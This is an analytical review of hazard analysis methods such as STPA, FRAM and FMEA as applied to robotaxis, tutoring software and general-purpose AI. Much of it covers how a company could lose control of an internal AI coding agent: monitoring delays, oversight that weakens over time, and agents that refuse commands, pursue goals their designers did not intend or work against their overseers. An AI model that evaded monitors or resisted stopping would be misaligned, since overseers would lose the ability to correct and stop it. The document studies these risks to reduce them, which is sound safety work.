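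The objection holds only if the system searches well enough to find the gaps and gains something by using them. The reply depends on more assumptions, four in all. The remaining harmful plans must be harder to carry out than the harmless ones. The system must have the capped goal its designers wrote, not a different one it acquired in training. The constraints must also leave room for useful work. A one-minute deadline, for example, would make almost any program safer, but no program could run a factory under it. Designers must also have the chance to watch constraints fail on systems too weak to do lasting damage. Neither side has measured how quickly the risk falls as constraints accumulate, but the objection becomes more serious as systems get better at searching.

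### Duties to act, and constraints that conflict

Weld and Etzioni's prohibitions have a useful property: no set of them can be contradictory. A program satisfies a prohibition on disturbing condition $C$ if, whenever $C$ holds in the initial state $W_0$, it also holds in the state $W_j$ after every action $j$:

$$W_0 \models C \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C$$

A program told not to disturb "the door is open" and not to disturb "the door is shut" can obey both prohibitions by leaving the door alone. It doesn't have to repair violations that existed before it started. It refuses any order that it can obey only by breaking a prohibition.

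Doing nothing always satisfies these prohibitions because Weld and Etzioni assume that only the program changes the world. That isn't true on a road, as the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco showed. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis. Koopman and Widen suggest a constraint that requires action. A robotaxi would have to leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with lights and sirens is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates.

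Moving can also be the wrong response. In one accident that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck the pedestrian and stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. "Clear the lane after a collision" and "do not move until you know where the injured person is" are both sensible constraints, but they can conflict, so somebody has to decide in advance which takes priority.

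General duties to act are even harder to write. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni warn that an agent with a duty to prevent harm might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. It might also tidy up things a person was still using. Bajgar and Horenovsky avoid the difficulty by leaving positive rights to governments. Under their proposal, however, a household robot could watch its owner collapse and do nothing without violating any of the listed rights.

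Bajgar and Horenovsky expect some rights to conflict. A few, such as the right not to be tortured, always take precedence, but most give way in some circumstances. Courts weigh free speech against privacy in each case, so nobody can say in advance which will prevail. A list of 10 constraints has 45 pairs that might conflict, and a list of 20 has 190. If designers write down which constraint takes precedence in each situation, they are writing part of the ranking that a complete objective would contain.

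"Do not kill" is easy to write and to agree on, but someone must still decide how much risk of death is acceptable. A system that accepted no risk could do nothing, so Bajgar and Horenovsky want a threshold that is extremely low but not zero. For comparison, they calculate that Americans tolerate about 1.3 road deaths a year for every 10,000 vehicles, but think advanced AI systems might achieve far lower rates.

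### People writing constraints for a tutoring program

Mandel and colleagues also tested how well people without AI training can write constraints for a real system. Riddle Books is an educational game in which children draw diagrams of mathematical word problems. Education experts wrote about 100 hints for it, and the game's developers wanted an AI system to learn which hints help most in each of about 540 situations. A hint that helps in one situation can mislead a child in another, for example by telling them to add a block that is already in the diagram. The constraints had to exclude such misleading hints but didn't have to identify the best hint, which the AI system would learn from results.

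Strict constraints were easy to write but not very useful in the hint system described in *Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019). The developers first allowed each hint only in the exact situation for which an expert had written it. The results were poor, probably because the system had too little freedom, so they paid online workers to decide where else each hint would be acceptable.

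Precision, the share of the workers' approvals that were correct, was 27% after a short tutorial and no better, at 25%, after much more training. When workers had to write an explanation for every "yes" but not for a "no", precision was 87%, compared with 30% for a group that took the same test without explanations. In a repeat of the experiment, precision with explanations was 73%. The 87% and 73% figures come from only 15 and 11 approvals, and the first author judged which were correct. Still, requiring explanations is an easy way to make people think before they permit something.

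Workers in another experiment wrote general rules by choosing phrases from menus, such as "the hint applies if the larger value is a bracket". The researchers spent about $109 on this task and the same on judging single cases. The last two rows of the table are estimates from the measured precision:

| | Judging single cases | Writing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 269 | 1,246 |
| Precision in a sample of about 100 | 24% | 41% |
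| Correct approvals | about 65 | about 510 |
| Wrong approvals | about 205 | about 735 |

At the speed of the pilot studies, one person would need about 700 hours to judge all 54,000 combinations of hint and situation, but only about nine hours to write a rule for each hint. The rules were also more often correct. But because each rule covers so many cases, the rules would have let the program give a misleading hint in more than three times as many situations. Mandel and colleagues suggest that bots posing as workers may have lowered the precision of the later experiments.

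None of the groups tried to write a complete objective, so the experiments don't show which is easier. They show that constraints can be hard to write even when the hazard is clear and the subject is primary-school arithmetic. They also suggest why designers might have people write the constraints and let a machine learn the rest. A program can learn which acceptable hint works best by trying several, but it would have to mislead children to learn which hints are harmful.

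### Language models as hazard analysts

A hazard analysis of a whole system takes far longer than nine hours. The ICI team that studied a phenol plant in the 1960s spent about 150 person-days on it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a paper from July 2026, describes the effort STPA requires as the main obstacle to its use. Researchers have been trying to reduce that effort with chatbots for several years. The paper cites Diemert and Weber, who asked in 2023 whether language models could assist in hazard analysis, and a later case study by Qi and colleagues that used ChatGPT for STPA.

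The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* divides the work between a language model and ordinary code. The model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. For every command in that structure, the code creates four blanks, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each blank or explain why that type doesn't apply. Other code then checks the results and flags constraints with vague words such as "adequate" or "timely". If errors remain, the tool won't produce a report for distribution unless an engineer overrides it in writing.

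The researchers used five models to analyze an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The choice of model therefore affects the analysis a great deal, though a longer list isn't necessarily better. The paper's experiments cost tens of dollars in total. Reviewing the output costs more, because an engineer who spent ten minutes on each unsafe control action would need about eight hours for the short list and 30 for the long one.

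The researchers also had the tool analyse itself, which they call "meta-STPA". Of the tool's 29 principles, 21 concern the quality of the analysis and 8 concern the machinery around the model, such as keeping a log of every request. The researchers counted how many of them appeared in the tool's analysis of its own design:

| Models | Analysis principles (of 21) | Machinery principles (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
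| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* interprets this as evidence that capable models can derive the principles from the tool's design. But the models had all 29 principles in their instructions during this test, so they may have repeated some of them. When the researchers removed the principles from the weaker pair's instructions, it found six of the eight machinery principles, up from three. Over three runs, it averaged 4.7 without the principles and 3.0 with them. An earlier run had shown the opposite, with coverage rising to all eight as the instructions grew stronger, but the researchers report that they could not reproduce it. The count is also crude because it comes from a program that looks for certain patterns of words.

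The principles had a clearer effect on behaviour. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, for example by tempting the model to invent a safety standard. Adding the 21 analysis principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect.

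No safety engineers have scored the tool's analyses, so these results don't show how many real hazards it misses. Its safeguards also depend on the model's own list of commands. If the model leaves a command out of the control structure, the code creates no blanks for it, and nothing alerts the engineer.

The risk of an unnoticed omission is greatest when a model analyses an agent built on the same model. Suppose the model fails to identify that the time of a clinic visit can be private. It will leave the disclosure out of its list of hazards and then, when acting as the agent, put the visit in an email. Engineers can have a second model repeat the analysis, and the tool reports where the models disagree. But this comparison won't reveal a hazard that both models miss, and models trained on similar text may well have similar gaps. A human reviewer should therefore look for missing entries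 as well as wrong ones.

### The limits that AI developers publish

The companies that build general-purpose AI publish a few firm limits and leave the rest to the model's judgement, rather than relying on constraints alone or trying to write a complete objective.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic also uses it in training. The Decoder reports that an earlier version was essentially a list of principles, and that the current one keeps rigid rules only for a set of "hard constraints". Anthropic limits these rules because, it says, a model has to apply broad principles to situations nobody foresaw. One of the constraints, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026), is that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity. The legal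 scholar Yuval Shany, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that the document also ranks priorities and distinguishes strong duties from weak ones. Such rankings help settle conflicts that a plain list of prohibitions would leave open.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *Model Spec* (2025) set out three goals, which were to make models useful, prevent serious harm to users or others, and protect the company from legal and reputational harm. An STPA analyst would call both kinds of harm losses. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The new version keeps firm boundaries, but the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions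 don't cover.

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code that ranks human control above capability and above finishing a task. Under the draft, Microsoft's models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published in September 2026, and plans to guide development with a revised version from 2027.

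It is unclear whether any of the three companies derived its limits from a hazard analysis. If one published such an analysis, outsiders could see which dangers the company had considered and point out any it had missed.

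## What has hazard analysis found when applied to general-purpose AI?

Hazard analyses of general-purpose AI have found problems mainly in the organisations that build and use the models. Developers' public safety plans leave some important duties unassigned, commands to stop an agent can come too late, and human checks can weaken through ordinary use. Most of this evidence comes from outside researchers working with public documents, and nobody has confirmed it inside a particular company. Developers themselves mostly look for a few known types of catastrophe.

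### How developers look for risks

Many of the largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find and limit catastrophic risks. Mylius (2025) notes that these frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. The paper, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, is an early application of STPA to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

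Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 32%. No company scored above 10% on searching for unknown risks. None describes a process for discovering a type of risk that isn't already on its list, though Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, may reveal new risks. Nine of the twelve monitor only two to four types of risk, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. Most don't explain why they left out others.

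These scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, which may be more or less than they do. For example, Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but this doesn't raise its score unless its framework commits the company to continuing the practice. Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026, after the assessment, so its scores may be out of date.

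*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a related gap in many frameworks, which focus on what a model can do or tends to do and pay less systematic attention to how people deploy it, including who has access and what other software it connects to.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, which they can do by following a voluntary code of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers following the code identify the risks before each major deployment decision, estimate their likelihood and severity, and decide whether they are acceptable. If any are not, the developers add safeguards and repeat the process.

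Developers identify risks by compiling a list from set types, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). These include risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society. This resembles the first step of STPA, in which analysts list losses, but it doesn't involve working out who controls what. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to model providers, not to the AI systems built on their models, although one of its principles is to assess risk in context. The rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement planned from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

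California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must also cover risks from models that a company uses internally. Developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of those internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a vague framework would be hard to violate, and Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

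### A sepsis alarm and an image generator

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. One is a simple statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Another learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. Only the third case, text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards, involves general-purpose AI.

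The image models were the hardest to set a boundary for. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague, because users can ask for almost anything and analysts can't tell whether anyone could control a given hazard. They instead analysed the making and publishing of one output, such as a storyboard, which people can control through the prompt, the safety filters and the decision to publish. But an analysis of storyboards provides little information about other uses of the same model. The losses included loss of creativity, diversity and accessibility, which are more open to dispute than a plane crash.

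One hazard of the sepsis alarm is that a doctor misdiagnoses a patient. Even if an audit finds the model accurate enough, a doctor who trusts it too much or misunderstands a warning could still order the wrong test. If the hospital requires doctors to act on every warning, the alarm is effectively a controller in STPA's sense, even if its designers meant it only as advice.

Across the three cases, Rismani and colleagues also found that retraining, updates or wider use can change what a model does faster than people adapt the safeguards. Analysts rarely consider this type of loss scenario for conventional systems. Other loss scenarios were organisational. Developers used data from teams they had no contact with, and an analyst might not have time to check the data before a launch.

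Rismani and colleagues turned their adaptations into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One author carried out all three analyses and the others reviewed them. None of the systems was a general-purpose agent. Because results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions, they recommend having several people analyse a system and comparing their lists.

### How people could lose control of an AI system

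*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines a single control loop, in which people supervise a system that contains AI. For each part of the loop, it lists reasons why the people might lose control. Analysts can use the list as prompts when they write loss scenarios for a real system.

Some of the reasons concern the supervisors. They may be unwilling to switch off a system that their business depends on, or they may relax safety rules after a quiet period that was only luck. The AI may act faster than they can respond, or be more capable than their tests indicated. Other reasons concern the AI, which may have a goal its designers didn't intend and obey only the commands that don't interfere with that goal. It may also disobey because it correctly recognises that a command would put the system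 in a dangerous state. A constraint that the AI must obey every command could therefore cause a hazard.

Barrett and colleagues tried the list on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to search chats for bomb threats, and found that many of the prompts applied. They didn't compare it with other methods or cover groups of interacting agents, AI systems that supervise other systems, or systems that improve themselves. They consider it an open question whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. The list is also generic. A sample entry gives the hazard only as "System safety constraint X not met", so analysts have to supply the constraint for their own system.

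### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a specific use of general-purpose AI in more detail. They considered a generic developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write the company's own software, and reconstructed its safeguards from laws and from documents published by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They assumed that the developer already monitors the agent, restricts its access and has people review its code, then asked what could still go wrong. Fillingham also worked on the Barrett study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

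By loss of control, Carlucci and colleagues mean that people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They list six losses:

- intellectual property or other proprietary information
- integrity on ethical standards or safety policies
- the company's reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- regulatory compliance or legal standing
- human control over internal infrastructure or code

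Deaths are not on the list, because the researchers treat them as losses to society rather than to the company. This keeps the analysis manageable, but harm to outsiders then counts mainly through its consequences for the company. The researchers identify eight hazards that could lead to these losses:

| Hazard | State of the system |
|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more permissions than its task requires |
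| H-2 | The agent's work enters the company's systems without effective independent verification |
| H-3 | Critical monitoring data reach people only after automated filtering |
| H-4 | Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
| H-5 | The agent works on a problem beyond its validated range |
| H-6 | The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene |
| H-7 | The system under evaluation influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data |
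| H-8 | Technical dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown |

### From H-4 to three constraints

Carlucci and colleagues invert H-4 to get constraint SC-4a: safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. Under SC-4b, if the model does exceed its safeguards, the system must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can handle. After a loss, SC-4c requires the company to halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm, and restart it only once the safeguards have passed validation.

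SC-4a isn't an exact inversion of H-4. Safeguards that are far too strict don't "match" the model, so they fall under H-4 as written, but SC-4a allows them. The study also lists stopping an agent that is working normally as an unsafe control action and links it to H-4, which makes sense only if H-4 includes excessive caution. An engineer tracing the constraints back to their hazards would have to ask which meaning the researchers intended.

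### Duties with no named owner

Carlucci and colleagues also looked for gaps in how the company is supposed to be run, using Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for systems that exist only as a general description of how they should operate. Analysts check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate. The researchers wrote the description from public documents and found about 50 items that were missing, incomplete or inconsistent.

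The documents name nobody to carry out four control actions:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the regular summaries for California
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also describe software that enforces limits on the agent, but not who writes its rules. Reviewers check each code change separately. Without someone responsible for the rules as a whole, a company could approve many small exceptions without noticing how loose the rules had become.

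Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may well have assigned these duties without publishing the names. They also report that a named officer can expand the use of a model before a full audit, but that nobody has the corresponding power to reduce it. Their own table supports only a narrower claim. In it, the same officer has authority to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, but no named person can pause or restrict a model already in use.

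### Stopping the agent too late

For the STPA part of the study, Carlucci and colleagues drew a control structure with three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the agent itself. They found 22 unsafe control actions. In one, the safety team stops the agent only after the agent has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the danger but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue. In other scenarios, each team assumes that another is handling the problem, or an employee knows the agent should be stopped but would face personal consequences for stopping it.

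Where a company's public documents state a figure, people review a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. If an agent makes a harmful change in the first minute of an hour-long session, nearly 90 minutes could pass before anyone reviews it. Some agents work for a day at a time, so the delay could be much longer. Automatic filters can block certain actions immediately, so the delay matters most for harm that the filters don't recognise.

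A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios for this part of the study, and another instance of the model grouped them into about 30 types. The researchers checked the results but warn that using a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

### Checks that weaken through ordinary use

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts model work as a set of connected activities. They ask whether normal variation in several activities could combine to cause harm even though nothing has failed. The researchers modelled six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing it and setting policy, and found four patterns:

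- **Gradual drift.** Staff grant more exceptions and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while the same reviewers handle more code. Since all the checks depend on the same policies and face the same pressure to work faster, they loosen together.
- **A sudden mismatch.** The company upgrades its model overnight, but the monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- **A shifting baseline.** The agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate until reviewers are judging its new work largely against its earlier work.
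- **Anchored reviews.** Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, then confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently.

Analysts are supposed to use FRAM by observing people at work, but these researchers had only documents. The patterns are plausible, but the study doesn't show that they occur at any company. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its overseers.

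The study doesn't rank its hazards or patterns, because that would require data on how often incidents happen and how much harm they do. Carlucci and colleagues also expect that other analysts working from the same documents would identify different hazards. A developer would probably need to check the findings against its own records before deciding which problems to fix first.

### Would testing the model have revealed the same problems?

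Carlucci and colleagues claim that their findings would not have emerged from analysing the model alone. This is true almost by definition of the organisational findings, since no test of a model can reveal who has the authority to pause it. But ordinary tests can reveal some of the unsafe control actions they list, such as an agent writing insecure code or running commands beyond its task. H-4 depends on such tests, because a company has to measure a model's capabilities before it can compare them with its safeguards.

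Testing the model alone is also a weak baseline, because developers already do more. The documents behind the study describe exercises in which an agent is told to attempt sabotage, to test whether the monitors notice. They also disclose the 30-minute delay and gaps in monitoring, and Anthropic states that it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model. Some of the study's findings therefore connect problems that developers had already reported. Nobody has compared the three methods with the full range of checks that a developer uses, so it's unclear how much the methods would add.

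Rismani and colleagues make a similar claim about the sepsis alarm. They are right that an accuracy audit wouldn't reveal a doctor's misplaced trust. A trial with doctors could reveal it without STPA, but STPA gives the hospital a reason to run that trial.

### Are the constraints precise enough to check?

Most of the constraints in Carlucci and colleagues' study need more work before an engineer or auditor could check them:

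| Constraint | What a checker would still need |
|---|---|
| SC-1a: The agent has only the permissions its task requires | A list of the permissions each task requires |
| SC-2a: The agent's work undergoes effective independent verification | A test for "effective" and "independent" |
| SC-4a: Safeguards match or exceed the model's capabilities | A way to measure both on a common scale |
| SC-6a: The delay in detection and intervention is shorter than the agent's "operational velocity" | A deadline, since a time cannot be shorter than a speed |

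The unsafe control actions have the same problem. An engineer can stop an agent too late, "after model has refused commands multiple times", or too early, before it is clear that the model is unresponsive. The study doesn't specify how many refusals separate too early from too late.

Engineers could make some of these constraints checkable by narrowing them. One part of SC-4a might become "no agent may use a new model until staff have tested the monitors on that model". An auditor could check this by comparing the dates of two records. The rule would prevent the sudden mismatch after an upgrade, although it wouldn't show that the test was any good. For SC-6a, the company could use software to hold back an agent's changes until monitoring of the session is complete.

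Analyses of narrower systems lead to precise constraints more easily. Doshi and colleagues could check whether the recipient of an email was attending the event it mentioned. The hazards in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* include unlogged calls to the language model and instructions that change between runs. Ordinary code can detect both, but there is no equally simple test for "capability" or "autonomy".

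In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) consider deriving safety requirements one of the most significant challenges for advanced AI. Engineers in other industries can derive them from regulations and standards, but frontier AI doesn't yet have equivalents. In the meantime, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers report figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of exceptions, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Regulators could use these to spot drift before anyone agrees on a limit. Because some figures could help an attacker, Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing only summaries and giving the details to an auditor in confidence.

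### What counts as a hazard in a safety case?

Feakins and colleagues study safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Nuclear and aerospace companies have used them for decades, and some AI developers now include them in their frameworks. Researchers disagree about which hazards a safety case for frontier AI should cover.

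According to Feakins and colleagues, an influential proposal by Clymer and colleagues considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Another, by Buhl and colleagues, has a broader scope that includes, for example, a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. A narrow scope lets analysts concentrate on the worst outcomes, but Feakins and colleagues object that it leads to inconsistencies. Safety engineers already treat a wrongly specified goal as a hazard because it is a potential source of harm. Under a damage threshold, the same wrong goal would be a hazard in one model but not in another, depending on how much damage analysts expected. The threshold would also exclude psychological harm from a chatbot that flatters its users.

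STPA avoids part of this problem because it separates losses from hazards. Stakeholders can decide to consider only losses of a thousand lives or more, and a hazard is then any state of the system that could lead to such a loss. STPA doesn't determine who should choose the losses, a question Feakins and colleagues also raise.

Another disagreement is whether a capability can be a hazard. In an example safety case, Feakins and colleagues treat deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its designers' goals) and the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as "hazardous events". Under the *STPA Handbook*, both would be possible causes of a hazard, like brake failure, because each describes one component. The hazard would be a state of the whole system, such as "someone without authorisation can get usable weapon instructions". The system might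 enter that state because the model has dangerous knowledge, but also because staff set a filter wrongly or gave the wrong customer access.

Ziosi and colleagues follow a risk-management standard that defines a hazard differently, as a property, condition or state that can itself cause harm, such as high voltage. The standard classes other contributors as "risk sources", and they put unclear decision authority in this group. Under that definition, the lack of anyone responsible for deciding to pause a model is not a hazard, so a safety case that covered only hazards could leave it out. A developer that equates hazards with dangerous capabilities can look for them by testing its models, but one that uses STPA's definition also has to examine its own staff, rules and deadlines.

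## How many hazards do these methods find, and how many do they miss?

Few researchers have measured what share of the hazards an analysis finds. Their results range from about half to nearly nine in ten, partly because some compared the analysis with past accidents, others with a second team's list, and others with a statistical estimate of the total. STPA usually produces a longer list than the older methods, but it sometimes misses hazards that they find. There seem to be no comparable measurements for AI systems.

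### The claim that STPA finds everything

Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods such as fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP. They claim that in all of them STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure. They also say that STPA took much less time and money. The *STPA Primer*, an earlier guide by Leveson and others, likewise calls the causes identified with STPA a "superset" of those identified with other techniques.

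Leveson created STPA and Thomas extended it, so neither is a neutral judge. Their handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops instead of listing the evaluations.

In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, Teikari (2014) reviewed several comparisons for the Finnish research centre VTT. In one, a team from MIT and Japan's space agency, including Leveson, applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft. They found every cause in the agency's existing fault tree analysis, along with others such as delayed commands. In another, a student at McMaster University in Canada compared STPA with an earlier FMEA of a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant. STPA found more hazards and causes, but none of the additional ones was particularly significant. Teikari considered the experience with STPA very positive, but wanted more experience from people other than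 Leveson and her students.

### An experiment with 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three methods at the University of Stuttgart. They formed three groups of seven students and gave each group three systems to analyse: train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system. Every group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once each, on a different system each time. Before each task the students had two hours of training in the method, then up to two hours to derive safety requirements for the software. The averages were:

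| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements ("recall") | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA gave the most requirements and covered the most types, such as missing inputs and wrong outputs. It took 23% longer than FMEA and 32% longer than fault trees, which doesn't fit the claim that STPA saves time. But it took the least time per requirement, because it produced so many more of them.

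The recall figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be each method's share of everything the students wrote down. If all three methods had produced the same ten requirements and no others, each would have a recall of 33%, even though none had missed anything that another found. STPA's recall of 44% therefore doesn't mean that STPA found 44% of the real hazards, and it doesn't show whether STPA found what the other methods did.

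The differences in recall were statistically significant, but they come from only nine group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis. The researchers counted the requirements and didn't compare them with known accidents. They also published another paper on STPA with Leveson in the same year, so they weren't complete outsiders.

### Eight hazards that only FMEA found

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues checked which hazards both methods found. They studied a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA and found 22 hazards. Beer, who had not seen those results, used FMEA and found 21.

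Together the two lists contained 30 distinct hazards. Both analysts found 11 of them, Sulaman alone found another 11, and Beer alone found the remaining eight. (A diagram in the paper gives 13, nine and eight, apparently because two of the shared hazards on Sulaman's list each correspond to two on Beer's.) Only STPA revealed several ways the car might brake for no reason. Only FMEA revealed that the system might fail to hand braking back to the driver, and that an attacker might pose as one of its measuring devices.

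This comparison appeared three months before the *STPA Handbook* and contradicts the handbook's claim about "all" evaluations. A defender of STPA could reply, perhaps correctly, that the method covers commands that the equipment doesn't carry out, so a better analyst would have found the braking problem. With only one analyst per method, we can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Beer had 20 years of experience in industry, while Sulaman had about five in research. But the same objection applies to many comparisons that favour STPA.

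Sulaman and colleagues found STPA better at explaining causes, particularly delayed or missing signals between components. The two methods did about equally well on software errors, and neither found a hazard caused by human error, perhaps because the system involves so little human input. The researchers said they were confident that STPA had identified an "almost complete set" of hazards, but their paper lists eight that it missed.

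### Tests with a withheld accident

A stronger test is to have analysts study a system that has had an accident they don't know about, and see whether they predict it. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the US electricity industry, tested several methods this way. Slides by Thomas describe the test as a blind study of a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system. Teikari, citing the *Primer*, reports that the methods included fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, and that only STPA revealed the scenario behind a real accident at a plant of that design. This is good evidence for STPA, because the analysts couldn't adjust their work to fit the accident. But it concerns a single accident, and the account comes from STPA's developers.

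*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes a larger test at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Fifty-nine of its staff attended seminars and workshops on STPA. In the workshops, groups of two to eight people analysed real control systems from the nuclear industry. Each system had flaws that its designers and reviewers had missed using other methods and that had led to at least one incident, but the participants were not told about the flaws or incidents. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

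The test shows that people can learn STPA quickly and use it to find serious problems. No group used another method, so the test can't show whether STPA works better than the alternatives. A fresh team using FMEA might have found the same flaws. Thomas doesn't report how many flaws each group missed or how many false alarms it raised. The groups' limited scope may also have pointed them towards the right part of the system.

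The commission's staff worried most that a plant operator would rely on one design, without a backup of a different design, and justify this by claiming that STPA had identified all significant hazards. The staff said they did not understand well what affects the quality of an STPA and had no criteria for judging an analyst's competence. They wanted to try the method on a real project before evaluating such a claim.

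### Reliability, coverage and validity

Researchers in Finland began to measure the quality of hazard analysis in the 1980s. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, observed that critics often called such analyses incomplete, but that hardly anyone had evaluated them scientifically. Suokas proposed three measures:

| Measure | Question | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
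| Reliability | Do different teams find the same hazards? | Hazards found by one team, divided by all hazards found in the experiment |
| Coverage | Does the method find the hazards it is designed to find? | Hazards found with the method, divided by all hazards of that type found in the experiment |
| Validity | Does the method find the hazards that cause accidents? | Hazards in accident reports that the method found, divided by all hazards in those reports |

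If accident reports from a plant describe 20 hazards and a HAZOP had identified 14 of them, its validity is 70%. Reliability and coverage can both reach 100% while every team and every method misses the same hazard. Measuring validity can reveal the missed hazard, but only after it causes an accident, and some hazards may never cause one during a system's life.

In an earlier dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas applied these ideas to HAZOP and to a method for analysing workplace safety. Caseley, Guerra and Froome summarise the results in *Measuring Hazard Identification*. For HAZOP, coverage was 89% and validity 71%. Reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three experiments. Reliability fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted events that could lead to an accident and lasting conditions that made one more likely. In one case the most experienced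 analyst found the fewest hazards, and in another the analysis missed over 40% of the hazards in one part of the system.

Suokas attributes many of the omissions to how analysts search for hazards. In HAZOP, they work from prompts and rely on their imagination, whereas an algorithm would cover every case. STPA's context tables are closer to an algorithm, but only after someone has chosen the variables.

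### What four methods would have found in 69 incidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They listed the factors that contributed to each event and judged which ones analysts would have identified by applying four methods to the whole plant beforehand. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (for finding mistakes by operators), and the management oversight and risk tree (which covers management as well as equipment).

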